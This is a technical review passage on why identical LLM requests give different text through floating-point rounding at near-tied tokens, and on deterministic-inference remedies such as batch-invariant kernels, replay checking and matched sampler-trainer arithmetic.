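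To see what happens without such a margin, Islam and colleagues took the prompt "The capital of France is", which normally has a clear top token, and moved its embedding to a point where the top two logits were almost equal. They then tested a grid of offsets around this point, up to 10⁻⁸ in each direction in steps of 10⁻¹⁰, and recorded which token had the highest logit. About 16% of neighbouring grid points had different top tokens, and the grid broke up into some 800 separate regions. On a grid of this size, a straight boundary between two regions would separate fewer than 1% of neighbouring points.

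This shows that rounding makes the choice erratic once two tokens are tied, but it doesn't show how often ties occur. Khan and Kumar R's count of small margins in generated text is better evidence of their frequency, although it comes from one small model. The offsets were far smaller than any edit to a prompt, since even an extra space replaces whole embeddings. Islam and colleagues suggest that numerical instability explains a large share of the failures in systems where several models work together, but they didn't test such a system.

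### From one token to the next

Jaca and colleagues also followed disturbances while a model was writing. They added a tiny random change to the embeddings of a prompt, let DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B continue with greedy decoding, and compared pairs of runs. In about 90% of pairs, both runs chose the same tokens at first, and the distance between their hidden states sometimes shrank. Then one token differed, and the distance quickly rose to its maximum. The runs separate more smoothly when the distance is measured between the meanings of whole sentences.

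The latent phase comes from how greedy decoding feeds text back. If the same token leads in both runs, with a logit of 20 in one and 20.1 in the other, both runs append that token and read the same embedding at the next step, so the difference between the logits doesn't carry over to the next input. When the runs choose different tokens, their next inputs differ by the distance between two embeddings, which is far larger than the original disturbance.

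A disturbance in the prompt can persist through the latent phase only because each new token attends to the earlier ones. Jaca and colleagues tested this by letting each token attend only to a limited number of recent tokens.

| Size of attention window | What happened to the pairs of runs |
|---|---|
| One token | They never diverged |
| A few tokens | They diverged almost at once |
| Intermediate | They never diverged |
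| Large | They diverged after a delay |

With a window of one token, nothing can pass from one position to another. With a window of a few tokens, the disturbed end of the prompt makes up most of what the model reads, so the first tokens it generates may already change. With an intermediate window, enough of the context is undisturbed to keep the first tokens the same. These tokens then fill the window and push out the disturbed prompt before any token flips. With a large window, the prompt stays in the window, so the disturbance is still present when two candidate tokens are nearly tied.

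The stable intermediate case probably doesn't apply to ordinary rounding differences. Jaca and colleagues disturbed the prompt once, but a server with a changing batch can round differently on every pass, so the recent tokens would add new errors to the window.

Khan and Kumar R looked for such errors in the cached keys and values and separated them from the error of the current pass. A five-token pass over a clean cache showed only the error of the pass, and a one-token pass over a cache written by five-token passes showed only the error in the cache. The two errors were about equally large.

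The cached error was enough to change the text. In one test, Khan and Kumar R used a one-token pass wherever the five-token pass's choice would have differed from the reference, but left the cache as it was. Of 100 prompts, 49 still gave a text different from the reference, compared with 61 without any correction. When they instead used a margin threshold to decide when to correct, and rebuilt the cache with one-token passes each time, all 100 texts matched the reference.

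*MarginGate* (2026), by contrast, changed the batch size in BF16 and found no measurable drift in the cached keys and values before the first flip. Correcting only the newest cache entry after each flip kept the texts of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-14B identical. The results may differ because the errors had different sources. Khan and Kumar R changed the number of tokens per pass and didn't measure the cached error that batching causes. Both studies found that flips occur at small margins.

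Long texts diverge more often than short ones. Yuan and colleagues say that small errors accumulate while a reasoning model writes a long answer. But a long answer also contains more near-ties, and each is another chance for an error of constant size to flip a token. If each token had a 1% chance of flipping, half of all texts would diverge by token 69 even if the error never grew. The results of *MarginGate* favour this second explanation. Khan and Kumar R's results do too, since every flip in their texts occurred at a margin of 0.375 or less. However, those texts were at most 128 tokens long, so they are weak evidence about answers of 10,000 tokens.

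Once a token has flipped, the original error hardly matters, because the model writes the rest of the answer from a different context. Du and colleagues call the tokens after the flip a cascade, and define its length as the total number of tokens minus the position of the first divergence. A flip at token 100 of a 1,000-token answer therefore starts a cascade of 900 tokens.

### Whether to call this chaos

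Islam and colleagues and Jaca and colleagues both describe this behaviour as chaotic. In mathematics, chaos occurs in a system that follows fixed rules, never settles into repetition, and amplifies tiny differences exponentially on average. If δ(0) is the initial difference between two runs, the difference after t steps is roughly

|δ(t)| ≈ |δ(0)| · e^(λt)

The number λ is the Lyapunov exponent, which is positive in a chaotic system. With λ = 0.1, a difference grows tenfold about every 23 steps until it is as large as the system allows.

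Jaca and colleagues argue that language models fit this description because small disturbances eventually produce very different texts while normalisation keeps the hidden states within bounds. They add that plots showing when the hidden states return close to earlier ones resemble those of known chaotic systems, and that the last layer's states seem to stay within a small, structured part of the available space.

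But Jaca and colleagues' measurements don't show steady exponential growth. The difference stays latent and then jumps, so exponential curves fit the data poorly, and the researchers say they can't estimate a reliable overall Lyapunov exponent. They instead use the number of tokens before the first divergence. This measures sensitivity, but a system can be sensitive without being chaotic. All their results on generated text come from one model with 1.5 billion parameters. They repeated the analysis of individual layers on a second model, Phi-4-mini, with similar results.

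Islam and colleagues use the word differently, to mean the erratic effect of rounding on very small changes. One of their experiments suggests that the network itself is not erratic. They estimated the model's sensitivity in its most sensitive direction and got a value above 900, although the theoretical maximum was 615. Averaging 100 evaluations with tiny random offsets removed the rounding noise, and the estimate settled near 600.

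A Lyapunov exponent is well defined if the model feeds back a continuous quantity instead of a token. *Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback* (Jones, 2026) studies such a loop, which is similar to some recent methods for reasoning without writing out each token. At each step the program feeds back the average of all token embeddings, weighted by their probabilities. In the weather example from the first section, at T = 1, the next input would be 49.0% of the embedding of "sunny", 44.4% of "warm" and 6.6% of "awful". A small change in the logits always changes the next input a little, because the program never picks a single token, a step that could discard the change.

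Jones kept the prompt fixed and gave the model only the latest average, so every step applied the same function. To measure λ, Jones ran a second copy of the loop that started one millionth away, reset the gap to one millionth after every step, and averaged the gap's growth. The loops either became chaotic or settled into repeating text such as "is it is it", depending on the temperature and on a fixed vector added inside the network. Temperature alone produced chaos in 11 of 14 models of the usual dense type.

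Near-ties matter in this loop too. With only two tokens at T = 0.1 and equal logits, a tiny change in the gap between the logits changes the first token's probability by 2.5 times that amount. If the gap is 1, the factor is about 0.0005. In the model that Jones studied most closely, the extra vector inside the network made small differences grow more, mainly by making more tokens compete.

Jones then tested rounding directly by running loops twice with different batches in a 64-bit number format. Of 192 chaotic loops, 190 moved more than 1% apart, at about the time predicted from λ. Of 192 repeating loops, 182 stayed within 1% of each other for all 1,500 steps. When Jones kept the matrix shapes the same, the two runs matched to the last bit. In BF16, almost all pairs separated within one or two steps, whether the loops were chaotic or repeating, because the rounding error was so large that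 it didn't need time to grow.

Jones points out that ordinary generation differs from the loop because its context grows with every token. As the temperature falls to 0, the loop approaches greedy decoding, but with a fixed prompt and a one-token window it has finitely many possible inputs, so the text must eventually repeat and can't be chaotic. A growing context never returns to an earlier state, so this argument doesn't apply to ordinary generation, and neither do the exponents measured in the loop. For ordinary text, the evidence supports calling models sensitive to small errors at near-ties, but none of these studies shows that they are chaotic in the mathematical sense.

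Jones also tested whether chaos in the loop predicts mistakes in ordinary sampled answers by giving Qwen2.5-7B 4,000 multiplications of two-digit numbers. The model was 7.1 percentage points less accurate on prompts whose loop was chaotic. After Jones controlled for the difficulty of each multiplication, the model was 0.15 points more accurate on those prompts, with a 95% interval from −1.4 to 1.7.

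## How often identical requests give different text

At temperature 0, a model gives the same text each time if the computation is the same. Khan and Kumar R ran Qwen3-0.6B twice on 60 prompts, with one prompt at a time and one token per pass, and all 60 texts matched. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty, in their study of fine-tuning, ran a similar check in every experiment and never saw a token change. But the computation often differs between two identical requests, because the server batches them differently or sends them to different hardware. When this happens in BF16, most long answers differ.

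PyTorch's settings for deterministic computation don't make the BF16 and FP16 number formats give the same text. When Du and colleagues ran TinyLlama with the settings on and off, the text in each format didn't change, and the two formats matched on only 41% of prompts either way.

### Repeating a request on one machine

Khan and Kumar R had Qwen3-0.6B write up to 128 tokens for each of 150 prompts on a single GPU, first one prompt at a time and then in batches of four. The batched text differed for 104 prompts, or 69%. This difference isn't purely an effect of batch size. Prompts in a batch must have equal lengths, so the batched runs also included filler tokens, and adding filler tokens to single prompts changed 68% of the texts.

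Larger models show the same effect. In the Thinking Machines experiment with 1,000 requests about Richard Feynman, the answers were identical until token 103, where they split into groups of 992 and 8. After 1,000 tokens there were 80 distinct texts, and the most common appeared only 78 times. Two answers picked at random would therefore match less than 8% of the time. The group of 8 can account for at most 8 of the texts, so the other 992 answers must have split into at least 72 texts after token 103.

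Eighty is also far fewer than 1,000, which suggests that the server computed the request in a limited number of ways. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty found evidence for this in a smaller model, Qwen2.5-0.5B. Batches of 16, 32 and 64 shifted the logits by amounts with identical statistics, probably because the software added numbers in the same order for all three.

Users of a commercial service can't see which hardware or batch size was used for their request. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) reports that OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini gave distinct outputs in about 24% of repeated runs at temperature 0, compared with about 9% for Llama-3.1-8B. These figures may make the answers look more consistent than they are. If the percentages are the number of distinct texts divided by the number of runs, the Feynman experiment would score only 8%, although two of its answers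 picked at random would rarely match.

### Changing the hardware

Yuan and colleagues tested how much the hardware matters by running four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters in twelve configurations, which combined two types of GPU (the L40S and the A100), two or four GPUs, and batch sizes of 8, 16 and 32. The two reasoning models could write up to 32,768 tokens per answer, and the other two up to 2,048. A problem counted as divergent if any of its twelve greedy answers differed from the others.

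According to the paper's main text, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B diverged on over 90% of the MATH500 problems in BF16 and on 2.2% in FP32. An appendix table gives 99.6% and 5.8% for the same model and problems. By either set of figures, FP32 removes most of the divergence.

This model also had the largest spread in accuracy, with a standard deviation of 9.15 points on AIME'24 in BF16, compared with 5.74 in FP16 and zero in FP32. AIME'24 has only 30 problems, so each is worth 3.33 points. If the model had a one-half chance of solving each problem, independently in each run, the standard deviation would have been 9.1 points. On MATH500, where each problem is worth 0.2 points, the BF16 standard deviation was only 1.04 points.

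The 9.15 figure is not typical. It is the largest of the 20 BF16 results that Yuan and colleagues report for their four models and five benchmarks, and the next largest is 4.60. It is also imprecise. When they varied only the batch size on L40S GPUs, the standard deviation was 3.33 points with two GPUs and 13.47 with four. The other reasoning model had a larger spread in FP16 than in BF16.

Answer length varied more consistently. Yuan and colleagues calculated the standard deviation of answer length for each problem across the twelve configurations, then averaged over problems. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B in BF16, this average was 9,190 tokens on AIME'24 and 2,774 on MATH500. The maximum possible, if half the answers to every problem stopped immediately and the rest ran to the limit, is about 17,100. The models that don't reason at length had averages of 211 and 119 tokens on AIME'24.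 Yuan and colleagues point out that this variation is a problem for research on making reasoning models write shorter answers, since a change of hardware could look like an improvement.

Cooper and colleagues isolated the effect of GPU type by running three models in BF16 on a single A100, L40S or H100, always with a batch size of 32. They repeated each run with three seeds and counted a problem as divergent if any two GPU types gave different answers at the same seed. The table gives the share of divergent problems and the mean first-divergence index. GPQA-Diamond contains graduate-level science questions.

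| Model | GSM8K | MATH500 | AIME'24 | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 67%, token 65 | 80%, token 106 | 87%, token 153 | 31%, token 114 |
| Qwen3-4B | 71%, token 99 | 84%, token 204 | 100%, token 204 | 99%, token 131 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 89%, token 104 | 93%, token 189 | 100%, token 208 | 100%, token 145 |

The median share is about 88%. The reasoning model, in the last row, often writes thousands of tokens per answer, so if its outputs diverge around token 100 or 200, nearly the whole answer can differ.

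Cooper and colleagues also compared runs on the same GPU that differed only in the seed. Greedy decoding ignores the seed, so any differences came from how the server grouped the requests. Between 0% and 25% of these pairs differed, depending on the model and benchmark. Comparing this rate with the rate for different GPUs doesn't show how much more the GPU matters than the batch. Each problem had nine chances to diverge between GPUs (three pairs of GPU types at three seeds), while the same-GPU rate counts each pair of runs separately.

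Comparisons between studies need the same caution. Khan and Kumar R compared two ways of computing each text, while Yuan and colleagues compared twelve, so their rates would differ even if each change of configuration had the same effect.

### Precision, near-ties and length

Cooper and colleagues offer a simple model that explains most of these rates. A token flips between two GPUs only if the difference in rounding reverses the top-two margin. If g is the margin and Δ is the amount by which the margin changes between the GPUs, the chance p that a given token flips is

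p = ½ · P(g < |Δ|), averaged over the values of Δ

The factor of one half is there because the change is equally likely to widen the margin or narrow it. If every token has the same chance of flipping, the share of answers with L tokens that diverge is

1 − (1 − p)^L

To estimate p, Cooper and colleagues measured the margins at 2.6 million positions. Most margins were wide, with medians between 4 and 19 depending on the model. About 1% were below 0.1, and below that point the share of margins smaller than x was roughly proportional to x. The share was about ρx, with ρ between 0.06 and 0.17 for different models. The number of expected flips in an answer is therefore about

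½ · ρ · |Δ| · L

so it doubles if the model has twice as many near-ties, if the rounding differences are twice as large, or if the answer is twice as long.

The median change in the margin between GPUs was 0.063 in BF16. With ρ = 0.1, that gives p ≈ 0.3%, so about 27% of answers would diverge within 100 tokens and 96% within 1,000. In FP32, the median change was at most 0.000036, so about 0.2% of answers would diverge within 1,000 tokens and 2% within 10,000. This calculation uses the median in place of the full distribution, so it gives only the scale of the effect. Cooper and colleagues used the measured distributions, and their predictions were typically 1.5 times the observed divergence.

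The share of margins below a small threshold is proportional to that threshold, so ten times more precision means about ten times fewer flips. Only bit-identical results eliminate flips entirely. The measurements fit this pattern.

| Source | What differed between runs | What the rate counts | BF16 | FP16 | FP32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty | Batch of 1 or 32 | Single tokens that flipped | 0.98% | 0.14% | 0% |
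| Yuan and colleagues, MATH500 | Twelve configurations | Problems with different answers | 78–100% | 36–88% | 2–9% |
| Cooper and colleagues | GPU type | Problems with different answers | 31–100% | Not tested | 0–0.5% |

Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty's zero in FP32 comes from 32,640 tokens, which is too few to detect a rate of one in a million.

Later tokens also differ more often than earlier ones within single experiments. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) reports how often greedy tokens differed when only the batch size changed, for three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. In BF16, the first token of the answer differed in 2% of comparisons, and the token at position 20 differed in 25%. In FP16, the figures were 0.4% and 3.6%.

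Khan and Kumar R's data also provide a test of whether the risk of divergence per token stays constant. With speculative decoding, 32% of their texts had diverged by position 64. A constant risk would bring this to 54% by position 128, and the observed figure was 60%, with a 95% interval from 52% to 67.5%. This is consistent with a constant risk or one that grows slowly.

The output is therefore much less likely to change when a task needs only one token. *Same Text, Different Prediction* (2026) describes tests in which models chose a label for a text in a single step. Changing the batch never flipped a label with a high margin. When a model instead wrote 128 tokens with greedy decoding in BF16, the outputs from a batch of 1 and a batch of 32 diverged within 4 to 14 steps on all three prompts tested, and 91 to 119 of the tokens differed. In FP32, none of the three diverged. The researchers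 chose these prompts by their margins, so the results don't show how often ordinary prompts would diverge this early. The margin at the first token didn't predict which prompt would diverge first.

Longer outputs also seem to be the main reason reasoning models diverge more often. In Yuan and colleagues' FP16 results on MATH500, the two reasoning models diverged on 86% and 88% of problems, and the two others on 36% and 38%. All four models first diverged hundreds of tokens in, on average, so many short answers probably ended before a flip occurred. In BF16, where flips come earlier, the average position of the first divergence was 65 and 77 tokens for the reasoning models and 104 and 38 for the others. Reasoning models would have diverged clearly earlier than the others if they were much more fragile at each token. Yuan and colleagues did find that reasoning models often have small gaps between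 the top two tokens, so more frequent near-ties may also contribute.

The effect of batch size is less clear, partly because studies have compared different things. Yuan and colleagues varied the hardware at a fixed batch size and found that token probabilities varied more when batches were small. Fu and colleagues surrounded the same question with other questions on one GPU and found more variation with large batches. A larger batch there may pass through more sizes as its answers finish, which would give more ways to round. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty compared each batch with a run of the same text alone, and the typical shift changed by only 3% between batch sizes of 2 and 64.

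Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty's results also show that a test at a single text length can miss the effect of batching. With 256-token texts, batching changed the top-two margin at about 54% of positions. With 512-token texts, it changed none at any of the three batch sizes tested, so a developer who tested only that length could wrongly conclude that the server was batch-invariant. At 384 tokens, batches of 8 and 16 changed about 54% of margins and a batch of 32 changed none. These zeros are specific to one combination of model, GPU and software. On Apple's GPUs, the same operations gave identical bits with and without batching.

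### Token probabilities and temperatures above 0

Greedy decoding always picks the likeliest token, so its text changes only when rounding puts a different token first, and most effects of rounding stay hidden. Fu and colleagues recorded the probabilities of the ten likeliest tokens at each position. They ran 10 questions from MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, 50 times each in mixed batches of 2 to 16. The tests used BF16, four models and four kinds of processor, including one from Huawei. They analysed each answer only up to the point where any of the 50 runs diverged, so that the probabilities compared at each position followed the same text.

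Token probabilities between about 0.2 and 0.8 varied most, and those near 0 or 1 hardly varied. This pattern was similar for all the models and processors. Fu and colleagues also compared versions of Google's Gemma 3 with 270 million to 12 billion parameters and found no clear effect of size.

The logits themselves varied by similar amounts at every probability, so the difference comes from softmax. If a token has probability p and its logit rises by a small amount δ while the others stay the same, its probability rises by about

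p · (1 − p) · δ / T

The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 when p is 0.5, 0.16 when p is 0.2 or 0.8, and 0.01 when p is 0.01 or 0.99. A small change in a token's logit therefore has almost no effect on its probability when that probability is 99%. The table shows the exact result at T = 1 for a logit rise of 0.125, which is one BF16 step for logits between 16 and 32.

| Probability before | Probability after | Change |
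|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.1% | +0.1 points |
| 20% | 22.1% | +2.1 points |
| 50% | 53.1% | +3.1 points |
| 80% | 81.9% | +1.9 points |
| 99% | 99.1% | +0.1 points |

Most of the probabilities that Fu and colleagues recorded barely changed over the 50 runs, because at most positions one token has nearly all the probability. About 90% had a range below 0.01%, and about 1% had a range of 5%.

At temperatures above 0, these shifts can change which token is chosen even when the ranking of the tokens stays the same. A fixed seed therefore doesn't make sampled text reproducible unless the logits match too. Suppose two runs use the same seed, so they add the same random numbers to the logits. If rounding raises a token's probability from 80% to 81.9% in one run, the runs will choose different tokens at that position 1.9% of the time. Greedy decoding would choose the same token in both runs, because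 a token at 80% leads any rival by at least 1.39 in logits, far more than rounding usually shifts them.

When each run has a new seed, the random draws change the text far more than rounding does. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* reports that at a temperature of 0.7 nearly every run gave a new answer. Rounding then matters only if it changes how often particular answers occur. Fu and colleagues conclude that it probably affects sampled text noticeably, but they measured token probabilities, not answers. The shift from 50% to 53.1% in the table is hard to detect, because a standard test would need about 4,000 samples from each version to have an 80% chance of finding it. Shifts in opposite directions may also partly cancel out if the batch changes between requests.

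## Making inference deterministic

An engine that rounds the same way every time also writes the same text every time. Engineers can achieve this by fixing the order in which kernels add numbers, fixing the shape of the batches that kernels receive, or checking each answer against a repeatable computation. Computing with more digits helps even when the GPUs differ, but it makes a changed word unlikely rather than impossible.

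### Batch-invariant kernels

Thinking Machines rewrote the three operations whose results can change with the batch. The normalisation kernel computes each token's whole sum on one core. This leaves other cores idle when the batch is small, but that matters little because small batches finish quickly. The matrix multiplication kernel uses one configuration for every shape, without split-K. It was about 20% slower than cuBLAS overall, with a larger slowdown at very small batches.

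Attention needed two changes. The engine writes the new keys and values into the cache before the kernel runs, so the kernel reads one continuous list however the engine has divided the text. The kernel also splits the sum into parts of a fixed size instead of the usual fixed number of parts. With four equal parts, a list of 1,000 keys has boundaries at 250, 500 and 750, but a list of 2,000 has them at 500, 1,000 and 1,500, so the order of addition for the 1,000th token would change if the engine processed it as part of a longer text. With parts of 256 keys, the boundaries always fall at 256, 512, 768 and so on.

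These kernels made all 1,000 answers about Richard Feynman identical, but they also slowed inference. When Thinking Machines had Qwen3-8B write 1,000 answers of about 100 tokens on one GPU, standard vLLM took 26 seconds, the first deterministic version took 55, and a version with a better attention kernel took 42.

Later measurements of the slowdown vary widely. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025), which announced SGLang's deterministic mode, reports an overhead of 34%. Gond and colleagues found that this mode lowered throughput by 24% to 36% when the server worked through a fixed list of requests. When only one of eleven simultaneous requests needed a repeatable answer, throughput fell by 56%, because all eleven shared a batch and had to use the slower kernels. *CoRun* reports losses of up to 74%.

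Batch-invariant kernels can still give different results if the engine chooses among several of them according to the batch. SGLang and vLLM avoid this in their deterministic modes by using one conservative kernel for each operation. *Detent* (Xin, Feng et al., 2026) instead keeps the fast kernels and stops the batch from affecting the choice. Its program traces how the engine selects a kernel, finds the smallest set of values through which the batch affects the selection, and replaces those values with constants. For attention in Llama-3.1-70B, three constants were enough.

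Xin and colleagues tested Detent on two large models, each running on four H100 GPUs. Its median time per output token, averaged over several kinds of traffic, was 8% to 11% longer than that of the standard engines. The engines' own deterministic modes took 2.4 to 5.7 times as long as Detent by the same measure, though some of the largest gaps came from servers so overloaded that their queues kept growing.

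The constants have to suit the traffic. Processing long documents took up to 4.17 times as long with constants tuned for short chats as with constants tuned for those documents. Retuning the constants may also change the text the model writes, because different values can change the order in which numbers are added.

### Checking the answer against a replay

LLM-42, by Gond and colleagues, instead leaves most kernels as they are. It works because rounding differences rarely change any given token, and because most kernels add numbers in the same order whenever the batch has the same shape. The engine generates tokens quickly in ordinary batches of varying shape, then recomputes them in passes of a fixed shape. It sends the user only tokens that the second computation confirms or produces.

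Suppose the engine checks four tokens at a time.

1. The engine reads the prompt without mixing it arbitrarily with other requests. This makes the first output token repeatable.
2. It writes tokens 2, 3 and 4 in the usual way, in batches with other people's requests.
3. It feeds tokens 1 to 4 through the model again in a pass of fixed shape, which gives a repeatable version of tokens 2 to 5. If fewer than four tokens remain at the end of an answer, it adds filler tokens.
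4. If tokens 2, 3 and 4 match, it accepts them and also keeps token 5, which came from the repeatable pass.
5. If token 3 differs, it keeps token 2, takes token 3 from the repeatable pass, discards token 4 and continues from there.

The engine also replaces the cached keys and values with those from the repeatable pass. Matching the tokens is not enough, because Khan and Kumar R's experiments showed that rounding errors in the cache can change later text. Every check yields at least one new token, so the process can't get stuck.

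Checking a longer window of tokens in one pass takes less computation per token, but a mismatch near the start then wastes more work. When Gond and colleagues ran 4,096 chat requests on Llama-3.1-8B, the engine had to recompute 6.8% of tokens with 32-token windows and 46.4% with 256-token windows. They reduced both the checking work and the recomputation by checking short windows from eight requests together. More than half of the requests never needed a correction.

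LLM-42 lets users choose which requests need a repeatable answer and skips the check for the others. In a test with eleven requests, one of which needed a repeatable answer, it produced 911 tokens per second, about 2% fewer than the standard engine and more than twice as many as SGLang's deterministic mode.

LLM-42 loses this advantage when many requests need repeatable answers. Xin and colleagues ported it to a newer version of SGLang and compared its median response time with that of Detent, which makes every answer repeatable. LLM-42 took 15% to 20% longer than Detent when 2% of requests needed repeatable answers, and about four to five times as long when all did. But with long documents and no live traffic, LLM-42 had slightly higher throughput when at most 20% of requests needed repeatable answers.

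Other systems keep the batch shape constant while the model is writing. *CoRun* pads each batch to a set number of rows. If that number is 32 and 20 requests are active, it adds 12 rows of filler. *BlockLock* (2026) fixes the batch size and layout of the runs that need to match, and uses the standard kernels.

### More digits, and the same digits on every GPU

The remedies so far make requests repeatable on one type of GPU. Yuan and colleagues tried to reduce differences between machines with a method called LayerCast. It loads the model in FP32, stores the weights of the linear layers (those that multiply by a weight matrix) in BF16, and converts each matrix back to FP32 just before using it. Storing the weights in BF16 rounds them identically in every run, so it doesn't make runs differ. LayerCast does the additions, whose order varies, in FP32.

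LayerCast makes rounding errors so small that they rarely reverse a near-tie between tokens, although the order of addition can still vary. With LayerCast, fewer than 3.4% of problems gave different answers when Yuan and colleagues varied the batch size and the GPUs. It used 34% less memory than full FP32.

Cooper and colleagues designed ReproFuse to fix the order as well. It follows four rules:

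- It multiplies and adds only with the standard FP32 instructions, whose rounding every GPU must implement in the same way.
- It never tunes itself to the local machine. The shape of the matrices alone determines the settings.
- When it splits a sum, it cuts the list at fixed points and adds the partial sums in a fixed order, without atomic adds.
- When a model is writing, the cuts don't depend on how many requests share the batch, up to 64.

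The output of the linear layers was bitwise identical on an A100, an L40S and an H100 in all seven test cases. ReproFuse was also faster than LayerCast in every test, by a factor of 1.17 to 1.43 on the A100 and H100 and 1.6 to 3.1 on the L40S. LayerCast writes a temporary FP32 copy of each weight matrix to the GPU's memory and reads it back, while ReproFuse reads the BF16 weights and widens them inside the processor. This halves the weight data the GPU must read, which helps most on the L40S because its memory is slow relative to its arithmetic.

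Cooper and colleagues then compared whole answers across the three GPUs, using three models and four benchmarks. With LayerCast, answers differed on one to three problems in five of the twelve model-benchmark combinations, and on none in the other seven. With ReproFuse, the text differed on only one problem, and the final answer was still the same. Two tokens were tied on the H100 but 0.0000038 apart on the other GPUs, because the H100's attention kernel had rounded differently.

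ReproFuse guarantees bit-identical results for the linear layers, but it doesn't guarantee identical text. The H100's logit margins matched the other GPUs' to the last bit at only 9.6% of positions, since attention and normalisation still use each GPU's own kernels. The texts still agreed almost everywhere because the remaining differences were tiny. A full guarantee across GPUs would also need a fixed order of operations in attention and normalisation.

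### What engines and providers support

vLLM's deterministic mode is still in beta, according to vLLM's *Batch Invariance*, a page of the engine's documentation. An operator switches it on with an environment variable when starting the server. It runs on recent NVIDIA GPUs and on some AMD and Intel processors, and the developers list the models they have checked, including DeepSeek-R1, several Qwen and Llama models and OpenAI's gpt-oss. For a model spread over several GPUs, the mode fixes the order in which the GPUs combine their partial sums, except for some unusual matrix sizes.

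By default, vLLM doesn't guarantee reproducible results. Its *Reproducibility* page adds that a live server can give them only with batch invariance, and then only on the same hardware and version of vLLM. A program that submits all its requests itself can instead make the scheduling repeatable, so that every run forms the same batches.

Qin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Vosti*, tested recent versions of both engines, vLLM 0.28.0 and SGLang 0.5.19. They compared the logits for the same text while changing the batch, the reuse of cached text, how the engine divided the prompt, and where it switched from reading to writing. They ran each deterministic mode with two attention kernels, FlashAttention-3 and one written in Triton, and the default modes with only FlashAttention-3. The table gives the number of comparisons, out of 784, in which every logit matched to the last bit.

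| Engine and mode | Attention kernel | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| vLLM, default | FlashAttention-3 | 282 | 78 |
| vLLM, batch-invariant | FlashAttention-3 | 784 | 209 |
| vLLM, batch-invariant | Triton | 784 | 447 |
| SGLang, default | FlashAttention-3 | 269 | 130 |
| SGLang, deterministic | FlashAttention-3 | 784 | 291 |
| SGLang, deterministic | Triton | 402 | 338 |

Both engines can therefore be fully repeatable for one model and not for another. Gemma 3, which is not on vLLM's list of checked models, limits some of its attention to a window of recent tokens. In both engines, FlashAttention-3 uses the longest text in the batch to decide whether the limit is needed, and this decision can change which version of the kernel runs. A mismatch in the logits usually leaves the text unchanged, so these counts overstate how often a user would notice a difference.

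Qin and colleagues also built an inference engine, Vosti, and used software to check a proof that its results don't depend on batching or caching. The proof relies on the compiler and the GPU behaving as specified. Vosti's outputs matched in all 784 comparisons for each of seven models. It generated tokens 1.36 to 3.19 times as fast as vLLM's batch-invariant mode, but it was slower than SGLang's deterministic mode.

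At temperatures above 0, the engine must also repeat the random draw. SGLang's deterministic mode derives the random numbers for each request from that request's seed, and LMSYS describes the mode as compatible with sampling. But Xin and colleagues found that a seeded answer changed in all 20 tests in which another request in the batch used greedy decoding or top-p, a setting that restricts sampling to the most likely tokens. The answers were repeatable when every request sampled with temperature alone.

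Customers of commercial services usually have less control, because the deterministic modes of vLLM and SGLang are server settings. Thinking Machines reported in September 2025 that commercial services were not deterministic in practice at temperature 0. A provider that adopted something like LLM-42 could let customers choose repeatable answers for each request.

### Matching the sampler and the trainer

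Developers also want repeatable arithmetic for reinforcement learning, which they use to train many reasoning models. A program called the sampler runs the model to generate answers, and a grader scores them. Another program, the trainer, computes the probability of each token in those answers and adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. On-policy methods assume that the answers were sampled from the same probabilities that the trainer computes. But the sampler generates one token at a time, while the trainer processes the whole answer at once and often uses different software, so the two round differently and compute slightly different probabilities.

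A common measure of the mismatch is the KL divergence. For each token the sampler wrote, it takes the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities, and it averages the results:

KL = average of ln(p_sampler / p_trainer)

If the sampler and the trainer compute the same bits, the KL divergence between them is exactly 0. If they don't, the trainer can correct for the difference with importance weighting, which multiplies each token's contribution by p_trainer / p_sampler. A token with a probability of 50% in the sampler and 53.1% in the trainer would get a weight of about 1.06.

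Thinking Machines trained a Qwen model with 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems in three ways. Without correction, the reward collapsed partway through, and KL spiked at about the same time, around step 318. With importance weighting, training went smoothly, and KL stayed near 0.001 with occasional spikes. With identical arithmetic in both programs, training also went smoothly, and KL was 0 throughout. Importance weighting can therefore prevent a collapse, but matching the arithmetic makes it unnecessary.

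Xin and colleagues report a similar experiment with a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model in BF16, using a training recipe that other researchers had already seen collapse. With standard software, the reward fell from 0.733 at step 299 to 0.436 at step 500, and the model's accuracy on AIME 2024 fell from 29.2% to 8.5%. With Detent in both programs, KL stayed at 0 until step 600 and the reward reached 0.843. They show one run of each kind, so the experiment gives little evidence of how often such a collapse happens. The researchers who first described this collapse proposed the simpler remedy of training in FP16 so that the two programs differ less.

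Even when the sampler is deterministic, the trainer must add numbers in the same order for their results to match exactly. In another test, Xin and colleagues paired SGLang's deterministic mode with a trainer that used batch-invariant operations. The two programs agreed to the last bit on 10% to 64% of tokens, depending on the training step. With standard software, the range was 1% to 48%. When both programs used Detent's kernels and constants, every token matched.

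vLLM's *No More Train-Inference Mismatch* describes the same approach with TorchTitan, a training library. The developers checked every kernel in both programs and used vLLM's own kernels in the trainer where necessary. Over 100 steps of training on school mathematics, Qwen3-1.7B reached a higher reward than it did with mismatched kernels, but the run was 2.4 times slower. Detent's cost was smaller, at 1.18 times the standard time per token in the experiment on collapse. According to Qin and colleagues, DeepSeek has built batch-invariant kernels into the software that trains DeepSeek-V4.

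### Repeatable answers and typical answers

Near-ties still occur in a deterministic engine, but it resolves each one the same way every time, so the same prompt always produces the same text. In the Feynman experiment, the standard engine wrote 80 different texts, while the batch-invariant engine wrote the same text 1,000 times. A user learns no more from those 1,000 runs than from one, and the repetition is not evidence that the model would usually write that text.

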